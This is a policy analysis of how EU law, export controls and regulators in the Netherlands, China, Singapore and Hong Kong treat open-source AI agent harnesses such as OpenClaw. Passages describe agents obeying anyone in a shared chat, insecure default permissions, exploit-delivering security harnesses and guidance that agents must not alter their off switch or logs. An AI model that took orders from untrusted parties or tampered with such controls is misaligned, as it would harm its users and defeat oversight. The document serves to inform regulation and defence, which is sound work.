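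Few others harmed by agents could claim under the directive. A hospital attacked by an extortionist can't, because only natural persons can claim. A job applicant unfairly ranked last by an agent can't claim for discrimination alone. National law separately determines whether the author might be liable for negligence or for helping a criminal.

The directive also has a confusing exclusion for source code. Under Recital 13, "the mere source code of software" is information, not a product. In a footnote to its draft on the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission interprets this broadly to mean that computer code itself is not a product for liability purposes. Taken literally, that would exclude nearly all software, which the same recital expressly includes. The recital more plausibly means code as something to read, like the text of an e-book. But many harnesses are written in languages such as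 Python, where users run the source files directly, so it is hard to say when such a harness stops being "mere source code", and the courts will have to decide.

### One harness as the money changes

The volunteer in Portugal, whose harness had no default model, now makes a commercial model the default and adds a feature that answers the user's messages. He publishes the harness, which is not high-risk, under the MIT licence. The table shows his likely position under different funding arrangements, except in the last row, which shows a company's likely position.

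| Stage | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby project | Probably not a provider | No duties | Excluded |
| Donation link | Probably not a provider | No duties | Probably excluded |
| Paid hosting | Provider, with Article 50 duties | Hosted version outside; download depends on how he sells the hosting | Hosted version covered |
| Company pays him, he keeps control | Unclear | No duties | Probably excluded |
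| Company takes over and presets its own paid model | Company is provider, with Article 50 duties | Company is probably manufacturer | Company probably liable |

At first the volunteer publishes the harness in his spare time and earns nothing. He then adds a donation link and soon receives more than the project costs him. Neither step changes his legal position much. If he started to withhold security updates from people who don't donate, he would in effect be charging a price, and would become a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act.

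He then starts charging €10 a month to run the harness on his own server for people who don't want to install it. This makes him a commercial provider under the AI Act, so the harness has to tell the people it writes to that it is an AI. The hosted version falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because the guidance excludes software that users only access remotely, but it falls under the Product Liability Directive, which includes software in the cloud. The volunteer could therefore owe compensation for defects in the service, even though the Cyber Resilience Act sets no security requirements for it.

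The free download is harder to classify. Under the guidance, an individual who offers both a free version and a paid one has no duties for the free one. But software used to sell another service is commercial, as with the VPN app. If the volunteer advertises the hosting only on a separate website, the download looks like an ordinary free version. If the harness itself has a button for buying the hosting, it looks like the VPN app, and he has to prepare for the manufacturer's duties that begin in December 2027. A button seems a weak reason for such a large difference, but the tests allow that result.

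Next, a company starts paying him a salary to work on the harness, and he closes the hosting service. He still decides what goes into each release. He again has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, because funding free software does not make its supply commercial. The AI Act has no such rule, so an authority could regard a full-time, paid developer with regular releases as acting in a business context, even though he sells nothing to users. The Product Liability Directive probably still excludes him, but an injured user could cite the salary to argue otherwise.

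Finally, the company takes over the repository and makes its own paid model the default. It now controls the releases and earns money through them, so it is the provider under the AI Act and probably the manufacturer under the other two laws. If it had taken over the releases but sold nothing through the harness and only used the code in its own products, it would have been a steward.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a developer's duties depend less on how much money they receive than on what it pays for. A developer whose sponsor pays them a full salary can have fewer duties than one who sells ten hosting subscriptions through the app.

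### Who is accountable for code that nobody sells?

One argument for the exemptions is that without them, volunteers would have good reason to stop publishing code or to publish it anonymously. OpenForum Europe's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023) recalls fears that, under the original proposal, any act of publishing code could lead to legal questions, obligations and the risk of fines. A volunteer who earns nothing from the code has no revenue to pay for a conformity assessment. If volunteers stopped publishing, the public would lose code that anyone can inspect and repair. It also seems fair to place the cost of testing on those who earn money from the software, since they can pay for it.

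Critics can object that the number of people who depend on a piece of code has little to do with whether its author sells it. In one of the Commission's draft examples, three companies build an individual developer's free software into their products and send him donations, yet he has no obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act. Stewards fill only part of this gap. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports on a white paper in which an open-source working group says that most projects have no steward. A steward must be a legal person, so a few volunteers who have never formed an organisation can't be one.

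Defenders of the exemptions reply that the duty falls on integrators, the businesses that build the free code into their own products. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to check the free components it uses, report flaws to their maintainers and share its fixes. The Product Liability Directive holds the manufacturer liable if a defective component makes its product harmful. The AI Act requires a company that turns a free harness into a recruitment system to assess the whole system.

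Making the integrator responsible works well where a business sells a finished product, because the integrator knows what the product is for, can warn its customers, and can choose another component if the code is bad. It works less well under the AI Act, because Article 25(4) frees the author from helping the integrator. The integrator then has to work out from the code what a proper manual would have explained. A large company can do that, but a small one may only be able to test the harness and hope it has found the main problems.

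The reply fails when there is no integrator. The hobbyist installs the harness from the repository, chooses the settings herself and connects it to her own email. No business has checked the code for her, and if the author is an unpaid individual, she cannot hold anyone responsible for a flaw in it under any of the three laws. Harnesses are especially exposed to this problem because people can install them directly and give them access to everything on their computers.

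## How regulators treated OpenClaw

People often install the OpenClaw harness themselves, without a business checking it first. When it became popular in early 2026, authorities in Europe and Asia responded mostly by telling people how to use it or not to use it, and did not regulate its publication. Their responses give some idea of what rules on use can achieve when the author has no matching duty.

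### The Dutch warning

On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned against OpenClaw and similar experimental agents. It urged users and organisations to keep such agents off systems that hold sensitive data, such as customer files, personnel records and identity documents. It also asked parents to check whether their children were running them at home. The trade site Security Management reprinted the AP's release under the title *AP waarschuwt voor grote beveiligingsrisico's bij AI-agents*.

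Ignoring this warning is not in itself illegal, but the warning can influence what binding law requires. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with security measures that match the risk, and its highest fines reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A Dutch company that gave OpenClaw its customer files after February would struggle to argue that it could not have known the danger.

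The AP stated that organisations and individual users are themselves responsible for complying with the GDPR. It added that both developers and users must limit risks in advance, even when the software is open source. It did not say which law puts this duty on developers. If it meant the GDPR, a developer would normally have to be a "controller" or a "processor", and most harness developers are probably neither.

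### Can an author be a controller or a processor?

A controller decides the purposes and means of processing personal data, alone or with others. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. If a company uses OpenClaw to rank job applicants, the company is the controller, because it chose to rank them and supplied their CVs. The provider of a hosted model that processes the CVs is usually the company's processor, but it also becomes a controller if it uses the CVs for its own purposes, such as training.

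An author who never processes the data can't be a processor, but he may still be a controller, since a controller doesn't need access to the data. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German training company was jointly responsible with Facebook for data about visitors to its Facebook page, although the company received only anonymous statistics. In 2023, the court held that a Lithuanian health body could be the controller for a Covid-19 app that it had asked a firm to develop, even though it had neither bought the app nor processed any data itself.

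An authority could use these rulings against a harness author, because his defaults may determine where the agent stores its memory and for how long, and which model receives the user's files, which are all decisions about means. But the health body wanted the app to monitor infections, and the training company wanted to promote its business, while a volunteer who publishes a harness has no purpose of his own for a stranger's emails. The better view is therefore that he is not a controller. Recital 78 of the GDPR supports this view, since it only encourages product makers to consider data protection, while the binding duty to build it in falls on controllers.

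The author's role under data protection law changes once he receives personal data. If his harness sends him crash reports that contain pieces of users' emails, he is the controller for those reports. If he hosts the harness for businesses, he is normally their processor.

The GDPR mostly does not apply to the hobbyist because it exempts purely personal or household activities, such as private correspondence. If her agent leaks a friend's emails, the friend probably has no claim under the GDPR against her or the author. The extortionist is a controller of the patient files he steals, so the GDPR applies to him, though he faces more serious liability under other laws.

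Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026) reports that in January the UK's data-protection regulator listed unclear controller and processor roles among the new risks of agents, but held organisations fully responsible for complying when they develop, deploy or integrate agents. The regulator's head called agentic AI a future concern even after the Dutch warning, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*.

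### The Dutch turn to the AI Act

Data-protection law gives regulators little power over developers, so the AP had good reason to look to the AI Act as well. It called for clarification at European level that the Act covers autonomous agents, since the Act's product requirements can keep unsafe systems off the market.

State Secretary Aerdts answered a member of parliament's questions for the Dutch government on 29 April (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026). Aerdts pointed to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as grading pupils, its duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and its systemic-risk duties for the most capable models.

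None of these rules would normally make OpenClaw's developers publish it with safer settings. Organising a private inbox is not a high-risk use, although under the European Commission's draft guidelines a harness could still count as high-risk if its author advertises it for any task. A notice that an AI wrote a message does not prevent a leak, and the systemic-risk duties apply to the company that makes the model. The Commission's preliminary view that the existing definitions cover agents partly answers the AP's question about coverage, but does not address its concern about security.

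On OpenClaw itself, Aerdts repeated the AP's advice to users. She also pointed out that Dutch public bodies must carry out an impact assessment before they use generative AI, including agents.

### China restricts OpenClaw and pays for it

Chinese authorities went beyond advice and restricted the use of OpenClaw, but mainly for people who work for the state. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Star. Some notices banned certain employees from installing it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. Others only required prior approval. Several recipients had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Bloomberg relied on unnamed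 sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify its account (Parashuraman, 2026).

Chinese regulators gave advice to users who were not covered by the restrictions on OpenClaw. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines, as 3DTested's *China restricts OpenClaw on state devices* reports, and the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance. China Daily's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* describes guidelines for individuals to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, without administrator rights, and for cloud companies to assess the security of their services and strengthen the protection of their servers.

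Meanwhile, cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi offered multimillion-yuan subsidies to start-ups building on OpenClaw. A government can keep an experimental agent out of its banks and pay firms to improve it without contradicting itself. But the subsidies probably also attracted more users, whom the notices to state bodies did not protect.

China's cybersecurity standards body, TC260, prepared more detailed guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) dates the draft to 31 March and the final version to 1 July. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) describes the draft as covering open-source agents of the "OpenClaw class". The draft recommended that individuals run such agents in a protected cloud environment and approve risky actions by hand. Companies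 were to keep a central register of approved agents and scan their networks for "shadow" agents, which staff had installed without permission.

The final guide drops OpenClaw from its title and covers agents generally. According to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), its main steps are to assess an agent before use, harden it before deployment, strictly control its permissions and erase its data when it is retired. MLex writes that the guide "requires" these steps, which is probably too strong, because another guide from the same series, *网络安全标准实践指南* (姚, 郝 and colleagues, 2026), describes the series as technical documents that offer practical guidance on standards. The laws behind the guide are binding, and they include China's cybersecurity, data-security and personal-information laws, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice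 Guideline*.

Between the draft and the final version, three Chinese authorities issued a national policy on agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) announced on 8 May. The policy, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), divides agents by area of use, much as the AI Act does. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to allow and apply measures such as filing (registration with an authority), testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the policy relies on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

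The policy also separates decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may make alone. That would be a useful design rule for a harness, because a developer could build it into the permission settings. But most of the policy sets goals for later rules. A recall would also work badly for open code, because OpenClaw's developers don't know who holds the copies and forks.

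The authorities also want agents to spread quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) cites a national target, set in 2025, of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027. A ban on publishing harnesses would conflict with that aim. However, TC260 has shifted some of its attention to suppliers. USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) describes 29 July drafts that contain security practices for providers of agent services, tools and AI browsers.

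### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore's guidance is the most specific about OpenClaw's defaults. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, a case study dated 14 May 2026 from the country's infocomm and media authority (IMDA), warns that the agent can open any file its user can open, unless the user turns on sandboxing. It may also take orders from anyone who posts in a shared chat channel. By default, it saves its activity logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart. IMDA therefore says users should "be prepared to implement appropriate guardrails themselves".

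IMDA recommends sensible guardrails. It advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data, and prefers several agents with narrow jobs to one with access to everything. Software outside the agent should enforce approval steps, because an agent can lose track of an instruction in its prompt. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the off switch, the logs or the network limits. Before deployment, the operator should ask the agent to do forbidden things and check that it fails.

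A company with an IT department can do all this, but the hobbyist probably won't set up an intermediary that supplies short-lived login tokens so that the agent never sees her passwords. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, gives individuals a shorter list of measures, including using an account without administrator rights, getting skills from trusted sources and installing updates promptly. Both documents are voluntary.

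On 16 March, Hong Kong's technology minister said the Digital Policy Office had told all departments not to install OpenClaw on computers connected to government networks, according to RTHK's *IT chief urges caution over OpenClaw security risks* (2026). The same day, the city's privacy commissioner's office (PCPD, 2026) advised organisations and the public to give agents as little access as possible and to download only the latest official versions.

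In August the office issued nine recommendations for organisations, announced in PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026). They draw on TC260's July guide and explain how to comply with Hong Kong's existing privacy law. The office recommends, for instance, that organisations choose agents with privacy built in and switched on by default. Such choices could put some pressure on developers, though developers who give a harness away lose no sales if a company picks another one.

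### The measures compared

| Measure | Addressee | Duty or advice | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch warning, February | Users, organisations, parents | Keep agents off systems with sensitive data | None of its own; GDPR fines possible |
| Chinese notices, March | State bodies, state firms and banks | Do not install, or get approval first | None reported; employers could presumably discipline staff |
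| Chinese policy, May | Regulators and the agent industry | Filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors | Depends on sector rules |
| TC260 guide, July | Individuals and organisations | Assess, harden, limit permissions, erase data | None of its own; existing laws apply |
| Singapore guidance, May | Individuals and organisations | Add safeguards, limit access | None |
| Hong Kong instruction, March | Government departments | Do not install on networked computers | None reported |
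| Hong Kong privacy guidance, March and August | Organisations and the public | Limit access, assess risks, keep human oversight | None of its own; privacy law applies |

Governments imposed the strictest measures as employers or owners. None of the measures was an order to OpenClaw's developers, although its creator, Peter Steinberger, was publicly known and had joined OpenAI in February.

### What rules on use reach and what they miss

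Rules on use work best where somebody controls which software other people install. A bank can ban a harness within days, search its network for copies and discipline staff who ignore the ban. It doesn't have to establish who the provider is or whether the developer made money. The ban can apply wherever the software came from, but one that names only "OpenClaw" could miss a fork with another name, so TC260's move to cover agents in general was an improvement.

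Careful users benefit too, because they now have several good checklists for using an agent safely. But the users who most need the checklists are probably the least likely to read a regulator's website.

These rules hardly affect the extortionist, who won't register his agent or ask for approval and has no compliance department. Some of the advice would even help him, since running the agent on a dedicated machine with separate accounts also makes his own systems harder to break into.

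Insecure defaults are a more avoidable failure. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reports that OpenClaw claimed more than three million users in April. If sandboxing is off by default, each user has to learn about the setting and turn it on, whereas the developers could turn it on for all new installations with one change. IMDA would reply that a personal assistant needs broad access to be useful, and that accepting the risk should be the user's deliberate choice. That is a good reason to let users disable sandboxing, but it doesn't justify leaving it off by default.

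### Did the warnings change anything?

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine, an order or a prosecution over the use of OpenClaw. In August, alongside its guidance on agents, Hong Kong's PCPD reported three ordinary enforcement cases, in which domestic helpers had given their employers' personal details to lenders without consent. All three received warning letters. The office can therefore act against individuals under existing law, but these cases began with complaints from people who had learned of the misuse, and people whose data passes through a stranger's agent may never find out.

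The warnings spread among institutions. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* passed the PCPD's alert on to the university's users, and *OpenClaw*, from Thailand's cybersecurity response team ThaiCERT, cited the Dutch warning. It is much less clear whether the warnings changed users' behavior. OpenClaw had three million users in April, after the Dutch and Chinese warnings, so these evidently didn't end its popularity, but the figure doesn't show how many people stayed away or tightened their settings.

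Slight evidence suggests more careful use in China. An April guide from a Chinese industry alliance (AIIA, 2026) describes trials of OpenClaw in finance, manufacturing and government that ran on private, isolated networks with minimal permissions. This would fit the notices that required approval instead of banning the software. But the alliance drafted the guide with companies such as Tencent's cloud business, which has an interest in adoption, and the guide doesn't compare the trials with practice before March.

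Repeated scans of the internet would be a better test. The security firm Censys counted more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet, many of them leaking login keys, according to Freshfields. A later count, adjusted for growth in users, could show whether people had followed the advice to take their agents offline, although it would also reflect changes by the developers. OpenClaw had released more than 100 updates by 27 April. IMDA notes that fixes were available for many of the known flaws by then, while new flaws kept appearing. Anyone who installed the updates got those fixes without reading a regulator's guidance.

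## Export controls on intrusion software

No authority that warned about OpenClaw ordered its developers to change or withdraw anything. But governments have tried to restrict the supply of other dual-use software, and export control has been the main international attempt to do so for hacking tools. Since 2013, about forty states have agreed to require licences for exports of certain software connected with breaking into computers. Security testers and spies use much the same code, so the officials who drafted that control had the same difficulty as anyone regulating harnesses.

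### Why states acted in 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It keeps a list for each and changes the lists only by consensus. Its 42 members include the United States, most EU countries, Japan, India and Russia, but not China or Israel. Members write the changes into their own law and make their own licensing decisions. Korzak (2025) points out in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* that the lists deal only with transfers and do not limit who may develop, own or use a listed item.

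During and after the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists and activists found that Western companies had supplied surveillance technology to repressive governments. Korzak names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team. The Wall Street Journal published a "Surveillance Catalog" of the industry's products. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), a think tank, critics singled out France and Britain for allowing such exports. Each country eventually proposed an addition to the Wassenaar list.

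The members agreed to both additions in December 2013. One covered systems that monitor internet traffic on the scale of a city or a country and caused little argument. The other covered items related to "intrusion software", and the United States took eight years to add it to its own rules.

### What counts as intrusion software

The definition has three elements, and software must meet all of them:

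- **Evasion.** The developer specially designed or modified the software to get past a device's defences. It may avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls. Or it may defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing or randomising where a program keeps things in memory.
- **A device.** The defences belong to a computer or a "network-capable device", which includes phones and smart meters.
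- **An effect.** The software extracts data, changes data, or alters the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

A note to the definition of intrusion software excludes debuggers, tools for reverse-engineering software, copy-protection software, hypervisors (which run several operating systems on one machine) and programs that owners install to track their equipment.

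A program that evades a hospital's antivirus software and copies patient files is intrusion software. A network scanner is not, because it only finds which machines and services respond. Many exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw, meet the definition because they are often designed to make a program run somebody else's instructions.

An agent harness normally isn't intrusion software. It runs on the operator's own machine, where it has no defences to evade, and sends commands or exploits to other machines.

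### The controls cover the tools around it

Wassenaar members listed systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also listed "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" means technical information such as designs and know-how.

In a commercial spyware product, the program hidden on a target's phone is the intrusion software, and it needs no licence under this entry. The entry controls the tool that builds a copy for each target, the server that delivers it, and the console from which a police officer operates it. Access Now, a digital-rights group, examined the technical documents of existing products, including those of FinFisher and Hacking Team, and found that the controls covered these supporting systems.

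This choice lets a traveller with an infected laptop cross a border without a licence, and lets an analyst send a malware sample to a colleague abroad. It also produces odd results. Some programs planted on a victim's machine can launch further attacks from there, so they are both intrusion software and tools for delivering it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the American controls, treats them as intrusion software, so the new entries do not cover them.

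A security harness is more like the controlled console than the uncontrolled program on the phone, because it chooses an exploit, sends it and keeps track of the machines it has entered. If the drafters had known about harnesses in 2013, they would probably have put them in the same category as the console.

### Why security researchers objected

Defenders use the techniques in the definition every day. Researchers often have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and the exploit may have to escape a sandbox. Penetration testers evade their clients' antivirus software to see whether anyone would notice a real attacker. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) observe in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that intrusion software is implicitly related to software vulnerabilities and exploits, which states had not regulated before.

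The control on technology for developing intrusion software caused particular concern because it might cover an explanation of how to write an exploit. Software companies often need such explanations to fix the flaws that exploits use. A researcher could send the exploit itself abroad without a licence, since the controls did not cover intrusion software itself.

Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials involved in the drafting never meant to cover legitimate research tools, but the group still had concerns about the technology control. Access Now was more positive. It judged the new entries narrowly tailored to products whose only purpose is surveillance, but recommended precautions against a chilling effect on research.

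Access Now was probably right about the products the drafters had in mind. But the entries on intrusion software described what the tools did, without mentioning surveillance, human rights or government customers, so the same description could fit a security tester's toolkit and one used by secret police. The American government soon confirmed that it read the text this way.

### The American proposal of 2015

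BIS published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015. Under the draft, controlled items included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to identify vulnerabilities, and controlled technology included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, apart from certain exports to or on behalf of the US government. BIS promised favourable treatment for most American subsidiaries abroad, some commercial partners in allied countries, and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would normally have refused a licence for any product with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an attacker's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's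 maker has not had a chance to fix. BIS could also have demanded the relevant source code.

A tester in Texas could have needed a licence before sending her tools to a client in Germany, and a multinational company could have needed one to move unpublished research between its own offices. Even within the United States, sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague can count as a "deemed export". Licensing delays matter in security work because attackers sometimes start using a newly disclosed flaw within hours.

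BIS received almost 300 comments. Commenters mainly complained that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the items governments wanted to control, that the licensing burden would fall on legitimate business that improved security, and that the technology control could cripple research. The government dropped the proposal later in 2015 and went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the control text.

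The negotiations of 2016 and 2017 led to three changes:

- The phrase "command and control" replaced the wording on operating intrusion software and communicating with it. It refers to remotely directing software on machines that an attacker has entered, so a security product that merely exchanges data with malware is less likely to fall under the entry.
- A new note excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", meaning in order to fix a flaw or deal with an attack. The recipient must be responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair.
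- Another note excluded products that only provide basic software updates, since an updater also delivers code that changes other programs.

The US government dates all three changes to December 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides on its list changes up to 2016 already contain the words "command and control".

The first and third changes improved the description of the tools, but no description could separate a tester's command-and-control software from a spy's. The note on vulnerability disclosure instead made the control depend on why people were sharing information and with whom. But it covered only technology, so the tools themselves stayed on the list whatever their user intended.

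### The 2021 rule looks at the customer

The United States adopted the amended controls in a rule that BIS published in October 2021 (Federal Register, 2021) and that took effect in March 2022. BIS kept the descriptions of the tools and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). A licence exception lets a seller export a controlled item without applying for permission if the sale meets certain conditions.

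The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, allows sales to most of the world. With some narrow exceptions, a seller cannot use ACE in four situations:

- The destination is under a broad embargo, as Iran and Cuba are.
- The customer is a government body of a country on any of five American lists of concern. This includes companies acting for the government and state-controlled utilities.
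- The customer is a private one in a country on either of two of those lists, which include China and Russia. American subsidiaries, banks, insurers and civilian hospitals can still buy, and so can anyone who needs the item to fix a flaw or respond to an attack.
- The seller "knows" or has "reason to know" that the customer will use the item against an information system without its owner's authorisation.

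The last condition depends on the owner's permission, which separates the tester from the extortionist in the hospital example. Nobody can tell from the code whether the owner has given permission, so BIS considers what the seller knows, or should realise, about a particular sale. A vendor does not have to prove that a customer is honest, but cannot disregard a warning sign such as a customer asking how to get into a competitor's network unnoticed.

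BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year, with total paperwork costs of $2,520. It assumed about half an hour per application and left out what companies spend on customer checks and lawyers, which is surely the larger cost. Even so, the rule is far lighter than the 2015 proposal, mainly because most ordinary sales no longer need a licence.

### The EU's catch-all

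The EU adopted the 2013 controls fairly quickly. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) then added a "catch-all" that can apply to "cyber-surveillance items" that are not on any list. These are dual-use items specially designed to monitor people covertly by taking or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

Article 5 of the regulation can require an export authorisation for such an item if the customer may use it for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, describes two triggers. The national authority can tell the exporter that the sale needs authorisation, or an exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must inform the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation.

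The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) treat a product as "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. An exporter is "aware" of a forbidden use only if it has positive knowledge of that use, so knowing that the use is possible is not enough. But exporters must take steps to find out, and the guidelines list warning signs, such as marketing that mentions covert surveillance, past misuse of a similar product, and a customer with close ties to a repressive government.

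The EU's catch-all is narrower than the American knowledge test in two ways. The American "reason to know" can include things a seller should have noticed, while the EU's "aware" requires actual knowledge. The American test also covers any unauthorised attack on a computer system, including one for money. Robbing a hospital isn't internal repression and would not normally count as a violation of human rights in the sense of Article 5, so the EU's catch-all would not normally cover it. According to the regulation's recitals, products for network security generally do not carry the relevant risks.

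The catch-all could cover a harness built to read journalists' phones, but probably not one built to test company networks, even if a police force used it to read a dissident's email. The main-purpose test resembles the AI Act's test of intended purpose, but it also depends partly on whether the product's technical features objectively enable covert surveillance, which an author can't change by editing a README.

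### Published code is exempt

These rules barely affect free harnesses, because American export law does not apply to most published software. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. The EU's control list has a similar exemption for software "in the public domain", which in export law includes copyrighted code that people can freely pass on. A public repository under the MIT licence meets both definitions.

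The American exemption for published software has limits. Encryption software is exempt only under certain conditions, although BIS applies a light rule to public source code and requires an email about it only if the encryption is non-standard. Files that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame remain controlled even after someone posts them online. The government could therefore try to write a similar exception for attack harnesses, but it would first have to describe them, which is much harder than describing a file for printing a gun.

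Export officials have good reasons not to restrict published code. Refusing one customer a licence achieves nothing once anyone can download the program, and researchers depend on publishing. In the United States there is also a constitutional reason, which dates from a dispute over encryption in the 1990s.

American rules then treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which American courts almost never permit.

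A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, an appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in 1999. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and that the export rules gave officials too much discretion to block publication. The majority stressed that its decision was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

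The 1999 opinion in Bernstein's favor is not a binding precedent. The appeal court withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Other appeal courts later accepted that code is speech but left the government more room to regulate what code does when someone runs it. In 2001, one of them upheld an order against posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs.

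A law requiring American authors to get a licence before publishing a harness would face Bernstein's argument. The government would reply that most people download a harness to run it, not to read it. That is true of hobbyists, but researchers study published harnesses, which include planning methods and long instructions in plain English. A narrower rule, such as one on a harness's default settings, would probably have a better chance in court.

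### A free harness and a paid one

Suppose an American developer publishes a security harness under the MIT licence. It scans a network, chooses exploits, delivers them in a form that avoids antivirus software, and controls the machines it has entered. She later founds a company that sells a closed-source version with a better planner and a larger stock of exploits.

The free version is normally exempt from US export rules because its code is published. If the code contains encryption, its developer has to check that it meets the conditions for exempting public encryption source code, which is usually easy. She doesn't need to know who downloads it, and a criminal in another country can get it as easily as a security tester. HexStrike AI, which its author released under the same licence, would be exempt for the same reason.

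The closed version requires several more steps.

1. **Is it the right kind of tool?** BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain that the controls cover penetration-testing tools specially designed to launch exploits or other malware that meet the definition of intrusion software. They don't cover scanners that only find flaws, or tools that aren't designed to avoid detection. This harness delivers and controls code that evades antivirus software, so it is covered.
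2. **Does it contain controlled encryption?** Many commercial testing products encrypt their traffic or crack passwords, and BIS then classifies them under its older encryption rules. Those rules have a licence exception of their own. Law360 (2022) reports that BIS added a matching limit on end use to it in May 2022, to close a potential loophole.
3. **Is there an export?** There is one if a customer abroad downloads the harness. BIS states that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export.
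4. **Who is the customer, and what does the seller know?** If the harness contains no controlled encryption, the conditions of ACE decide whether the company needs a licence.

The table shows how step 4 works for a few customers who want to download the closed version.

| Customer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security firm in Germany | No | Private customer in a country that is not on the lists |
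| Bank in China | No | Banks are exempt, even state-owned ones |
| Private software company in China | Usually | Exempt only for fixing flaws or responding to attacks |
| Police force in China | Yes | Government customer in a listed country |
| Firm in any country that plans to attack a competitor | Yes | The seller knows that the target has not agreed |

A company in the EU would have to check much the same list of tools, which the EU adopted from Wassenaar, but it could not use ACE, which is an American exception. If its harness only scanned for flaws and was not on the list, the catch-all would probably not apply either, because the harness's main purpose would be network security.

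Step 1 also depends more on a tool's design than on what it can do. These controls would not cover a closed coding harness, because it is not specially designed to deliver intrusion software. With a strong model, though, an ordinary coding harness such as Codex can do much the same work as a specialised hacking harness. An exporter of the specialised harness may need a licence while the seller of the general one does not.

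Hosting creates another gap. BIS's answer about remote testing suggests that the company does not export the software if it keeps the harness on an American server and lets foreign customers use it through a website, although sanctions and other rules could still prohibit the service. SIPRI identifies the same problem with spyware that customers use in the cloud and never download. The hosting company may have lighter duties under these controls than a seller who ships a copy, even though it could prevent misuse much more easily by monitoring its customers and cutting them off.

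### Did the controls reduce misuse?

Nobody can measure the overall effect of these controls well. Korzak notes that before anyone could assess it, states would have to gather systematic data on licence applications, approvals and refusals, and make it accessible. The main evidence is what happened to a few spyware companies.

Hacking Team, a Milan company, sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies. In July 2015 an intruder published its internal documents, which showed sales to governments with poor human-rights records, including Sudan's. Italy had given the company a broad export authorisation and revoked it only in 2016, after the leak had embarrassed the Italian authorities. The company then had to apply for individual licences for customers outside Europe, which did restrict its business. In 2019 a new owner took over the company and renamed it Memento Labs. In 2025 researchers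 at the security firm Kaspersky linked newly discovered spyware to Memento Labs.

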